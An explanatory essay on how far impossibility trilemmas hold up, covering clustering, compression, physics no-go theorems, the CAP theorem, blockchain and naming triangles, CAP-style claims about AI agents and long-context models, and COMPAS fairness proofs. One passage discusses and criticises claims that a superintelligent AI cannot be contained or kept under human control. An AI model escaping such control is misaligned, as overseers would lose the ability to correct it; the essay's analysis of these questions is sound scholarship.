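# How well impossibility trilemmas in AI safety arguments hold up

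## What an impossibility claim says and how it can fail

An impossibility trilemma is a claim that three desirable properties cannot all hold together. A famous example from economics is that a country cannot fix its exchange rate, set its own interest rates and let money cross its borders freely, all at the same time. Engineers have the CAP theorem about databases spread over a network, and project managers have the rule that work cannot be quick, cheap and good all at once. Impossibility claims are now common in arguments about AI safety and security. Examples include the claims that a risk score cannot be fair by every reasonable standard and that a language model loses ability as its developers make it safer. Some of these claims have been proved, while others rest on a series of disappointing experiments or only on a good slogan, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

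### Two out of three

People state a trilemma either as a choice among three bad options, with no fourth, or as three good things of which you can have at most two. The two forms are logically equivalent because each bad option is the loss of one of the good things.

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object of a defined kind has all of certain defined properties. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such results, lists among the best-known examples Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Not every trilemma is backed by a theorem, and a theorem can concern more or fewer than three properties.

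"At most two of three" is also weaker than it sounds, because it can be true even when two of the properties already conflict. For example, no whole number is odd, divisible by four and smaller than a hundred, but giving up the size limit would not help, since no odd number is divisible by four. A trilemma in the strict sense therefore needs a proof that the three properties conflict and, for each of the three pairs, an example that has both properties.

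The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg supplied all four in 2002 for clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups by the distances between them. Kleinberg asked for a method whose answer does not depend on the unit of distance, which can produce any grouping given suitable data, and which keeps its answer when points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move apart. No method does all three. But take a simple procedure that keeps merging the nearest groups, and vary the rule for stopping:

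- Stop at a fixed number of groups, and only the freedom to produce any grouping goes.
- Stop once the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart, and only the independence from units goes.
- Stop once that gap exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, and the method loses only its stability. Pushing two groups apart raises the largest distance, which can make other groups merge.

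An engineer can do something with that. It is a menu of three designs, each with its price.

### Four kinds of claim

Four different kinds of claim take the form "you can't have all of these". The first is a theorem whose assumptions hold where people use it. For example, no program can shorten every file without losing information. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share one compressed form, and no program could then recover both. The only assumption about the files is that they are strings of bits, which is true of every file on a computer.

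An impossibility claim can also fail because its theorem rests on assumptions that don't hold in use. Richard Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, describes an early twentieth-century paper proving that a chemical rocket could never reach orbit. (Lipton, a computer scientist, had lost the reference, so the story is better as an illustration than as history.) The physics was correct and the figures for the energy in the fuel were reasonable, but the author had assumed, without noticing, that the rocket's mass stays constant, when a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. A milder case is Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that a general angle can't be divided into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. The proof is sound, but it assumes an unmarked straightedge, and the division becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it.

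Other claims describe a trade-off observed with existing techniques. For example, hard disk makers want ever smaller bits. Small bits need a magnetic material that strongly resists changes to its state, or the data decay, but that resistance also makes the data harder to write. One solution is to heat the spot briefly during writing, so that the material is easier to change only at that moment. With any given set of techniques, the best achievable combinations of two desirable properties form a trade-off curve, and a new technique can move the curve unless a theorem rules that out.

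The remaining impossibility claims are design rules and conjectures. "Quick, cheap, good" is a design rule because nobody has defined "good" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A conjecture can be precise and still lack a proof.

Anyone who meets an impossibility claim can find out which kind it is, and how much it matters, by asking three questions:

1. Is there a definition of each property, and a proof that they conflict?
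2. Does the real system meet the assumptions of the proof? The premise that it does is the bridging assumption, and it usually goes unstated.
3. Is the thing ruled out the thing anyone needs?

A claim can survive the first two of these and still fail on the last. The theorem about compression is true and applies to every computer, yet people compress files all day, because the text and photographs they compress are full of repetition and they don't need to shorten every possible string. The halting problem is similar. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But as Lipton points out, the answer is easy to see for many real programs, such as those that only run loops with fixed bounds, which must stop. Microsoft's Terminator project was successful at finding programs that might hang the operating system.

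Three features of an impossibility theorem deserve suspicion. It may require a property to hold exactly when an approximate version with a stated error would be enough. It may cover every possible system when people care about only a few. Or it may be a worst-case result, which applies to the hardest instance of a problem rather than the ones that turn up in practice.

Suspicion can go too far, though. A mathematician who works on tilings replied to Lipton that people in that field regularly run into undecidable questions. In security, worst cases turn up because someone looks for them, as Lipton's own examples from cryptography show. A proof that nobody can break a code is also an impossibility proof, and attackers get past it by doing something its author did not allow for. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard's quantum scheme for exchanging keys came with a proof based on the laws of physics,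 but some real light sources sometimes emit several photons where the proof allowed for one, which made an attack possible.

### A survey of impossibility results in AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy collected impossibility results relevant to AI and sorted them by mechanism. They trace nearly all the results to a mismatch of size, in which something finite or small has to stand in for something larger.

The category of deduction covers limits on what a formal system can prove or a program can decide. It includes Turing's result on the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which extends that result to other properties of a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem is the basis for a claim that nobody can contain a superintelligent program by recognising in advance, in every case, whether it will harm people.

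Indistinguishability means that different causes produce the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. An observer who sees somebody lose at chess cannot tell whether the player is bad or is good and wants to lose. One theorem in the survey generalizes this by showing that nobody can tell from behaviour alone which part of it comes from an agent's preferences and which from its way of planning.

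Induction is difficult because finite experience fits too many explanations. The best-known results on this are the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible problems. That average gives every conceivable problem equal weight, but real problems have structure. According to the survey, some algorithms can do better than others once a theorist assumes some structure.

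Trilemmas fit naturally under trade-offs, where the survey puts the results on fairness and voting. The last category, intractability, covers things that are possible in principle but take too much time or memory. Some theorems in this category show how much efficiency a shallow neural network loses when it imitates a deep one.

The most useful part of the survey is a table that marks each result as proved, unproved or not rigorous. Of its 44 named entries, 31 count as proved without reservation about rigour, though some of these carry conditions. For example, a classic law of control theory about how much variety a controller needs to keep outcomes steady holds "under perfect information and infinite speed". Eight entries are wholly or partly unproved. They include Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target) and the thesis that no code of rules can capture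 morality. The table comments "just definitions" on another of the eight, which concerns limits to human comprehension of AI.

The remaining five are marked as lacking rigour. Three are Brcic and Yampolskiy's own new theorems, which they label proof sketches. The fourth is the claim that humans cannot precisely predict a superhuman AI, where they question the definition of "superhuman". The fifth, and most dramatic, is the claim that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. Yampolskiy had published that result alone, and he and Brcic criticise it strongly in their joint survey. The proof uses orders to build a self-referential paradox similar to "this sentence is false", and it concerns only explicit control, in which the machine takes every order literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the same proof would show that nobody can control a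 human being, or even themselves. People do control themselves, imperfectly, so the proof cannot be about the sort of control that matters in practice.

More generally, they found that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. For instance, several results on whether people can understand an AI's decisions define an explanation as a mathematical proof, so the limits of proof become limits of explanation. That definition doesn't fit some everyday requests for an explanation, since few people who ask a bank why it refused them a loan want a proof.

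The survey concludes that guarantees of perfect safety are impossible but probabilistic ones are attainable. Theorems support the first claim. The second is closer to a reasonable hope, because showing that an impossibility proof does not rule out a probabilistic guarantee is far from producing one. The survey also leaves open how much assurance would be enough.

### What to give up

Physicists have dealt with impossibility results, which they call no-go theorems, for longer than AI researchers have. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online reference work, notes that because these theorems typically depend on assumptions, they often serve to reveal loopholes. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) explains why physicists have so often misread them.

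On this account, a no-go result is a contradiction among five things: a goal, physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions, the framework in which the argument takes place (such as a particular theory), and background knowledge that the outcome must not violate. At least one of the five has to be given up, but logic doesn't determine which. Physicists tend to give up the goal, because nobody has reached it yet and everything else looks like established science.

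In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published a theorem about symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics unchanged. Some symmetries act on space and time, like a shift or a rotation. Others are internal, like exchanging protons and neutrons in interactions governed by the strong nuclear force. Physicists had hoped to merge the two kinds into one larger symmetry. Coleman and Mandula proved that, under five conditions, a theory can have both kinds but cannot merge them. Research on merging them then largely stopped.

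In the early 1970s three groups combined spacetime and internal symmetries, which the Coleman-Mandula theorem had seemed to rule out. They were working on other problems, and none of their first papers mentioned the theorem. They had dropped an assumption that nobody had listed among its conditions, which was that an ordinary Lie algebra, the standard mathematical tool, must describe the symmetries. They used a more general structure that had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s. The result is now called supersymmetry.

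A dispute over an older impossibility proof lasted even longer. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that quantum mechanics could not be completed by adding hidden variables, unseen quantities that determine what the theory leaves to chance. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that he had in effect assumed his conclusion. Other physicists, unaware of her objection, were still calling the proof decisive in 1963. John Bell criticized it in detail in 1966, and in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim.

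A trilemma presents three things we could give up. If Dardashti is right, we could also give up the mathematical model or the unstated assumptions. Lipton, writing from computer science, similarly advises looking hard at methods outside a given class after a proof that no method in that class can solve a problem.

Dardashti also points out that proving a goal impossible does not prove a weaker goal impossible. For example, a proof that nobody can guarantee a system's safety with certainty leaves open whether somebody can guarantee it with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A theorem's relevance can also depend on the purpose of the inquiry. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2016) argued that some quantum no-go theorems are striking as statements about the foundations of physics but have no force when the question is what people can build to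 imitate quantum statistics by classical means.

### Limits that people only believed in

All of this concerns claims that have a proof. The history of multiplication shows what can happen to a limit without one.

Computer scientists measure a multiplication method by how its number of steps grows with the number of digits, n. The school method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could do better. *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) reports that within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, had found a faster one. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four small products, while Karatsuba's needs three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8, and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two from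 the last gives 10 tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The saving compounds on longer numbers because the same trick works again inside each product.

The next proposed limit, n log n steps, lasted longer. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to it and conjectured that some method would reach it. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021) published such a method in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most specialists thought no method could do better, although nobody had proved it.

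In October 2026 OpenAI released an integer multiplication algorithm, found by one of its models, that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps for some constant ε > 0. Other contributors later verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and improved the bound. David Harvey, co-author of the previous record, was astonished. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) remarks that most of the results OpenAI released with it had at least been expected to be true, while this one had not. The constant is so small that the speedup is negligible for any numbers people will multiply, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use. The theoretical improvement is still huge, and for large enough n it far exceeds all earlier gains since 1971.

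Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), suggests, half joking, that people had been so sure of n log n because it looked pretty enough to be the answer. He applied the same test to multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The number of steps grows as a power of the table's width, and OpenAI had just cut the best known exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25. Gasarch thought 2.25 looked pretty too, and was ready to believe it optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days.

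On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so this time the neat number was correct. The earlier consensus had leaned towards 2, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of that value for decades. Within two months, experts saw one supposed limit disproved and learned of a real limit where many of them had expected none.

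A third result is a proved limit on how fast the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, can be computed. The standard method also took on the order of n log n steps, and OpenAI's model improved on that in October. In November OpenAI proved that the number of steps can't fall below n times the square root of log n, give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof is about linear circuits, the standard model for the problem, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two available values. The theorem sets no limit for programs that work directly on the binary digits of the numbers.

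## The CAP theorem and other pick-two claims about networks

The best-known pick-two claim in computing also began as an unproven belief, but a proof followed within two years. In 2000 Eric Brewer, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the internet company Inktomi, gave a talk about web services that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Companies do this so that the data survive a breakdown and users can reach a copy nearby. Brewer conjectured that no such service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance (CAP) all at once. A partition is a break in the network that stops messages passing between one group of computers and another.

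*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) traces the underlying trade-off to the 1970s. The trade-off became famous only when the growth of the web led companies to spread their data around the world.

### The proof

In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. They first had to define the three words:

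- Consistency means that all reads and writes fit into a single order in which each one seems to happen at an instant, as if one computer were handling the requests one at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished can't return the old value. Specialists call this linearizability.
- Availability means that every request that reaches a working computer eventually gets a response. There is no time limit.
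- Partition tolerance means that the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

According to the CAP theorem, no method of storing a value that people can read and overwrite can guarantee both consistency and availability on a network that may lose messages. Gilbert and Lynch proved it first for computers without clocks.

Suppose a server in Lisbon and a server in Oslo each store the price of a ticket, €50, and the link between them breaks. Someone in Lisbon then changes the price to €60. Availability requires the Lisbon server to confirm the change, even though it can't send a message to Oslo. Afterwards, someone in Oslo looks up the price, and availability requires the Oslo server to respond too. That server has received exactly what it would have received if nobody had changed the price. It would have to return €50 in that case, so it returns €50 now.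 But the change was complete before the lookup began, so consistency requires €60.

The argument holds however clever the software is. Any program in Oslo has the same information whether or not the price has changed, so it can't give the right answer in both cases. This would fall under indistinguishability in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey. The argument also holds for any number of computers, as long as the break divides them into two groups.

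CAP is a trilemma in the strict sense, since Gilbert and Lynch also showed that each pair is possible. Some of their examples have no practical use. A service that never responds is consistent even when the network breaks, because it never returns a wrong value, and one that always returns the original value is always available. In a more practical design, one computer holds the official value and the others forward requests to it. This keeps the data consistent, but some requests get no response during a break. If the network never breaks, the design is also available. Web caches, which return saved copies of pages that may be out of date, are available but not consistent.

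A designer might settle for a service that always responds and is consistent at least when no message gets lost. Without clocks, even that is impossible, because a server can't tell a lost message from a slow one. If the link in the ticket example recovers just after the Oslo lookup and every delayed message arrives, then no message was lost, but the customer in Oslo still saw the wrong price.

Timers change this if every message that isn't lost arrives within a known time. A server can then wait long enough for a round trip, conclude that a message was lost, and only then use its own copy, so customers see an old price only during a real break. The main theorem still holds with timers, because waiting can't bring the new price to Oslo while the link is down.

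### What changed while the theorem stood

By 2012 Brewer was calling the "two of three" slogan misleading. The theorem rules out only the combination of perfect consistency and perfect availability during a partition. Partitions are rare, and the rest of the time a service can have both. Even during a partition, designers can choose between the two separately for each operation, piece of data or user. An online shop can accept an order while the network is down and charge the card later. After the partition, the software merges the two sides' records and makes up for any mistakes. Brewer explained that the slogan had been meant to open designers' minds to databases with weaker consistency, when most were reluctant to give up any consistency.

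The slogan also wrongly implies that partition tolerance is optional. Designers cannot control whether a cable breaks, and if they assume it will not, their system will still lose consistency or availability when it does. Gilbert and Lynch's theorem describes a conflict between these two properties that arises during a partition.

Kleppmann objects to the theorem's definitions. Engineers normally measure availability as the percentage of requests that get a valid response in reasonable time. In the theorem, availability is a property that an algorithm either has or lacks. A service can take a week to respond and still count as available. So can an algorithm that shuts down every computer, because only working computers have to respond. But a service with excellent uptime counts as unavailable if a customer who can't reach the main server can't save a change.

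Because the definition of availability sets no time limit on responses, a server can wait for a partition to end, give a consistent response, and still count as available. So the theorem holds only if partitions can last forever. But in a partition that lasts forever, no method can achieve even eventual consistency, the weak guarantee that all copies agree in the end. The main theorem therefore doesn't show that weakly consistent databases can be highly available and strongly consistent ones can't, though people often cited CAP as proof of this.

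Kleppmann did find a version of the theorem that separates eventual consistency from linearizability. A service that must always respond, even when messages are lost, can guarantee the first but not the second in runs where every message eventually arrives. He called this "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result", and concluded of CAP that "although the formal model may be true, it is not useful". That seems harsh on the proof, which makes clear what a cut-off server cannot do, but it is fair as a warning to anyone choosing a database.

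Daniel Abadi, then at Yale, had meanwhile pointed out that CAP couldn't explain the databases companies were building. Yahoo's PNUTS is the clearest case. In normal operation it may return slightly outdated data, although CAP requires no sacrifice at such times. It does this for speed, because messages between continents take time and an extra tenth of a second can drive customers away. When a partition cuts off the main copy of an item, PNUTS by default refuses to update that item, which favors consistency over availability. Abadi combined the two trade-offs under the name PACELC. If there is a Partition, a system must choose between Availability and Consistency; Else, it must choose between Latency (delay) and Consistency. According to *NoSQL Databases* (2020), a formal proof of PACELC followed.

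The trade-off with delay rests on other theorems too, most of them older than CAP. Richard Lipton, who told the story of the rocket, proved one of them with Jonathan Sandberg. It concerns sequential consistency, under which everyone sees all changes in the same order but possibly late. Under that guarantee, the time a read takes and the time a write takes must add up to at least the network delay. A designer can make one of them instant, but not both. Kleppmann collected such results and proposed ranking guarantees by whether people have to wait for the network:

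| Guarantee | Must a write wait for the network? | Must a read wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential consistency | Yes, if reads are instant | Yes, if writes are instant |
| Causal consistency (nobody sees a reply before the question) | No | No |

This is more useful than a choice of two out of three, because designers can see what they must give up for each guarantee. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) extends this approach with a theorem that relates numerical measures of inconsistency, unavailability and network delay. CAP is a special case of that theorem.

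Google's Spanner database is the best evidence that CAP can matter little in practice. Spanner runs worldwide and is always consistent. During a partition, the side with a majority of the copies normally carries on and the other side loses access, so strictly speaking Spanner gives up availability. Brewer, by then a vice-president at Google, still described it in 2017 as "effectively CA", meaning both consistent and available. Inside Google it was up more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Chubby, an older Google system that faces the same trade-off, averaged 99.99958%, or a little over two minutes of downtime a year, counting outages of at least 30 seconds. Chubby failed so rarely that from 2009 its engineers occasionally shut it down on purpose to find out what depended on it.

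Google made network partitions very rare, mostly by running its own network between its data centres, each of which typically has at least three separate fibre connections. Few other companies could afford this. Network problems accounted for 7.6% of Spanner's incidents, compared with 52.5% for users' own errors, and had caused none of the large outages. But because of the distance, a consistent update across continents still takes tens of milliseconds or more, so Abadi's trade-off applies to Spanner even when the network is working normally.

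*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) makes a more radical attack on CAP, contending that it is not a law of nature because it depends on the assumption that information flows only forward in time, from sender to receiver. The theorem is indeed about a model, but the proof with two servers assumes only that no information about the new price reaches Oslo while the link is down. Anyone who wants to avoid the result by changing the model has to explain how that information would get there.

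### Names and blockchains

Zooko's triangle is a similar claim that has fared less well than the CAP theorem. In 2001 Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn claimed that names on a network can be at most two of the following: human-meaningful (people can remember them), secure (attackers can do little harm with them) and decentralised (they work without a central authority). Ordinary web addresses protected by digital signatures are memorable and secure, but depend on trusted central servers. The .onion addresses of the anonymity network Tor are secure and decentralised, because software computes each address from its owner's cryptographic key, but they look like gibberish. Nicknames that people pick for themselves are memorable and need no central authority, but nothing stops two people from picking the same one.

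The examples were convincing, but Wilcox-O'Hearn had no proof. In January 2011 the activist Aaron Swartz described a way to get all three properties, using the idea behind Bitcoin. Everyone shares one public list of names and their owners' keys. To add a name, a computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error, and each puzzle depends on all the earlier entries. If two versions of the list circulate, people trust the one that took more work. The first person to register "alice" then owns it, and a thief would have to redo all the work since that entry and overtake everybody else. Namecoin and several other systems implemented versions of this. Nick Szabo had already described a scheme with all three properties in 1998, three years before the conjecture, though it worked only up to a limit on the number of dishonest participants.

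The solution has drawbacks. Computers use electricity to solve the puzzles, and users have to store the list or rely on someone who does. Speculators can also register good names early and hold them without using them.

The word "secure" changed meaning as well. An .onion address stays tied to its key even if everyone else on the network is hostile, because anyone can check the match by calculation, whereas a name on a shared list is safe only while attackers control less than half of the computing power. The original triangle allowed this weaker kind of security, since "secure" meant only that attackers could do as little damage as possible. If Wilcox-O'Hearn had defined the word precisely, he might have had a theorem or noticed the counterexample.

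Blockchains got around Zooko's triangle but soon had a trilemma of their own. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularised the claim that a blockchain can have at most two of decentralisation, security and scalability. In the standard design every participant checks every transaction, so the network can process no more transactions than one participant's computer can. Requiring more powerful computers raises the limit but excludes ordinary people. Dividing the transactions among small groups also raises it, but each group is easier to attack. Buterin limited the claim to simple techniques and worked for years on complicated ones. The claim therefore describes a trade-off curve, and it has no accepted proof comparable to Gilbert and Lynch's.

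In January 2026 Buterin announced that Ethereum had solved the trilemma with running code. Two techniques were involved. The first, in use since December 2025, lets each participant download a few random pieces of a batch of data and infer that the whole batch is available. In the second, one computer processes all the transactions and publishes a short mathematical proof that it did so correctly, which everyone else can check quickly. Buterin himself said the second technique was fast enough but not yet safe enough.

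If it becomes safe, the curve will have moved a long way. A sceptic could still object that producing the proofs takes far more computing power than checking them. Decentralisation, which used to mean that anyone can do the work, would then mean that anyone can check it. That may be all most users want, but it changes the definition, much like the change that allowed Zooko's three properties to hold together.

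### CAP theorems for AI

Because CAP is so well known, its form has become a template for claims about AI. Examples include the alignment verification trilemma, which is about certifying AI systems, and the Rule of Two, which is about protecting them from planted instructions. The form is especially popular for claims about AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. At least three blog posts present a CAP theorem for agents, each with a different set of three properties.

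*The CAP Theorem for AI Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) uses autonomy, reliability and oversight as its three properties. Most unattended software keeps a log, which undermines the article's claim that a fast, reliable agent running unattended leaves no audit trail. *The CAP Theorem for Agents*, by the permissions software company Oso, uses capability, autonomy and permissions instead. Oso acknowledges that the trade-off only looks like a law of physics and that better infrastructure can solve it.

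The third post does attempt a proof. It is also called *The CAP Theorem for AI Agents*, and it carries an automated notice that LessWrong rejected it under a rule against text written with AI. It claims that no agent can be autonomous, reliable and creative, where "creative" means able to handle tasks nobody specified in advance. The post assumes that an agent always has some chance of error, and calls it reliable if the probability of at least one failure doesn't approach certainty as the number of tasks grows. That assumption and that definition already conflict. An agent that makes one error per thousand tasks, independently, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand tasks and a 99% chance in five thousand. With a reviewer who catches nine errors out of ten, it reaches the same probabilities after ten times as many tasks. So by the post's definitions no agent with a steady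 error rate is reliable, even if its tasks are routine and people watch it closely, and neither is Spanner. People need to know how often an agent fails and how much damage it does when it fails, and the argument sets no limit on either.

Research papers also make pick-two claims. *Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) proposes a "Model CAP Theorem", which states that a single language model can't maximise coverage, accuracy and performance together. The accompanying equation sets "learning complexity" equal to an unspecified function of the three, so it doesn't rule out any combination of them.

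Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, is much more careful. The counterpart of a broken network is a question that the available facts don't settle. For example, one student has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, another has 8.7 and severe need, and a user asks a language model who should get the scholarship. The claim is that no response can be all of the following:

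- strongly correct, which means that it follows logically from the facts given;
- strictly unbiased, which means that it prefers neither student without a reason in those facts;
- decisive, which means that it names a student.

Venugopal calls this a conjecture, but the argument given for it is a proof. A decisive response names one of the students. The facts don't entail either name, so the response isn't strongly correct. The facts also give no reason to prefer either student, so the response isn't unbiased.

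The argument proves more than Venugopal needs, though. A decisive response fails the tests for both correctness and lack of bias, so giving up one doesn't make the other achievable. The only pair a model can achieve is correctness and lack of bias, by declining to choose. Decisiveness therefore conflicts with each of the other two properties, which isn't a trilemma in the strict sense. Venugopal recommends avoiding the conflict with conditional advice, such as choosing the first student if the scholarship rewards merit and the second if it is for need. Most people who ask such a question would be happy with that, since few expect a decision that follows by pure logic from two lines of facts.

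The closest parallel to Gilbert and Lynch's proof is about how language models handle long texts. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, considers models that read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Three properties are desirable: the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, the model's memory doesn't grow either, and the number of facts it can recall grows in proportion to the length. Zhou's theorem is that no such model has all three, and a classification of 52 designs found no exception.

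The core of the theorem is a counting argument, like the one about compressing files. Identifying one item from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a million bits of memory can hold about 64,000 arbitrary items, however long the text is. Zhou uses information theory to extend the argument to models that sometimes make mistakes.

Unlike most other pick-two claims, this limit has exact definitions and applies to real systems. But it is only a limit on memory, because a model with fixed memory couldn't recall an ever-growing list however much work it did per token. Zhou writes that any two of the properties are achievable together, but on these definitions fixed memory and growing recall already conflict. Some successful designs also have fewer than two. The standard Transformer, the basis of most chatbots, has only recall, since its memory and its work per token both grow with the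 text. A model can also save the text to a file and look things up later, but then the file serves as memory that grows.

Gilbert and Lynch's theorem applies directly, rather than by analogy, to agents that share data, because they use the systems that CAP is about. An example is two agents selling seats from separate copies of a database when the link between the copies breaks. *Context Lake* (2026) adds a "Composition Impossibility Theorem" for agents that make irreversible decisions about shared resources at the same time. It states that separate data systems, each updating at its own pace, can't keep such decisions coherent if engineers combine them without changing what kind of systems they are. The paper proposes a new kind of system that handles all the relevant data together, so the claim limits one way of keeping decisions coherent but doesn't show that coherence is impossible.

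Agents also have problems that CAP doesn't cover. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) explains that theories of consistency for distributed systems treat each operation as a discrete event, while an agent's operations are long and unpredictable. An agent may read a file and spend several minutes generating a plan before making its changes. Another agent may rewrite the file in the meantime, even when the network is working perfectly.

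## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

The best-known impossibility theorems in AI are about fairness. Courts, banks and hospitals use software to estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, miss a payment or fall ill. There are several reasonable definitions of what it means for this software to treat different groups alike. In 2016 researchers proved that the main definitions conflict, much as Arrow proved that reasonable conditions on voting conflict. These proofs use exact definitions and apply to systems in daily use, unlike most arguments about AI agents that use the name CAP.

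### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Many American courts show the scores to judges who are deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted any score above 4 as high risk. Its main finding, as Green (2021) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, was that among people whom police did not arrest again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

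Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Other defenders of COMPAS found that this was also true of each individual score, a property called calibration.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both sides' claims using the records of 6,150 defendants. Some critics thought a cutoff of 4 was too low, but the gap in errors remained when the cutoff was raised to 7.

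### Why the numbers conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap follows from arithmetic. For any group, four numbers describe how a high-risk label performs:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with the label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who don't get the label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who do get it.

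In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the label catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each of these correct alarms there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 70% of those labelled high-risk reoffend, and the label misses 30% of reoffenders. If the first group has a base rate of reoffending of 50%, the label is applied correctly to 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly to 150 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. If the second group has a base rate of 30%, the label is applied correctly to 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly to 90 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of about 13%. This gap can arise without anyone being prejudiced.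 It shrinks as the base rates approach each other, so with base rates of 50% and 45%, the false positive rates are 30% and about 25%.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica's figure was higher mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants, and at the same PPV, identifying more reoffenders also produces more false positives.

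The identity still allows any two of the three measures to match, if the data permit enough accuracy. For base rates of 50% and 30%, the options look like this:

| What differs between the groups | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 70% in both | 30% in both | 30% and 13% |
| False negative rate | 70% in both | 70% and 30% | 13% in both |
| Predictive value | 84% and 70% | 30% in both | 13% in both |

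This is a trilemma in the strict sense, and the table lists the options to choose from, as the one for clustering does. These options can have serious drawbacks. Under the second, the court would miss 70% of reoffenders in the first group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that are probabilities. (This is the same Kleinberg who proved the clustering theorem.) They ask for three things:

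- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending, x the average score of its non-reoffenders, and y the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. If y is not 1, this gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p), so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate. If y = 1, then x = 0 and prediction is perfect. The criteria can therefore all be met only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

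Neither proof assumes anything about the source of the scores, which could be a neural network, a judge's intuition or a blood test, so the bridging assumption is easy to accept. The base rates may be misleading, however, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one group more closely, policing explains some of the gap between the recorded base rates and some of the unequal errors that result.

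### Conflicts between every pair

Researchers usually sort definitions of group fairness into three families:

- Independence: scores have the same distribution in both groups.
- Separation: scores have the same distribution among reoffenders of both groups, and likewise among non-reoffenders. This is what ProPublica found missing.
- Sufficiency: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. This was Northpointe's defence.

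When base rates differ, any two of these three criteria conflict. An earlier textbook had identified all three conflicts, and Smola and Smola (2026) prove them in *The Pokémon Theorem* and strengthen one of them.

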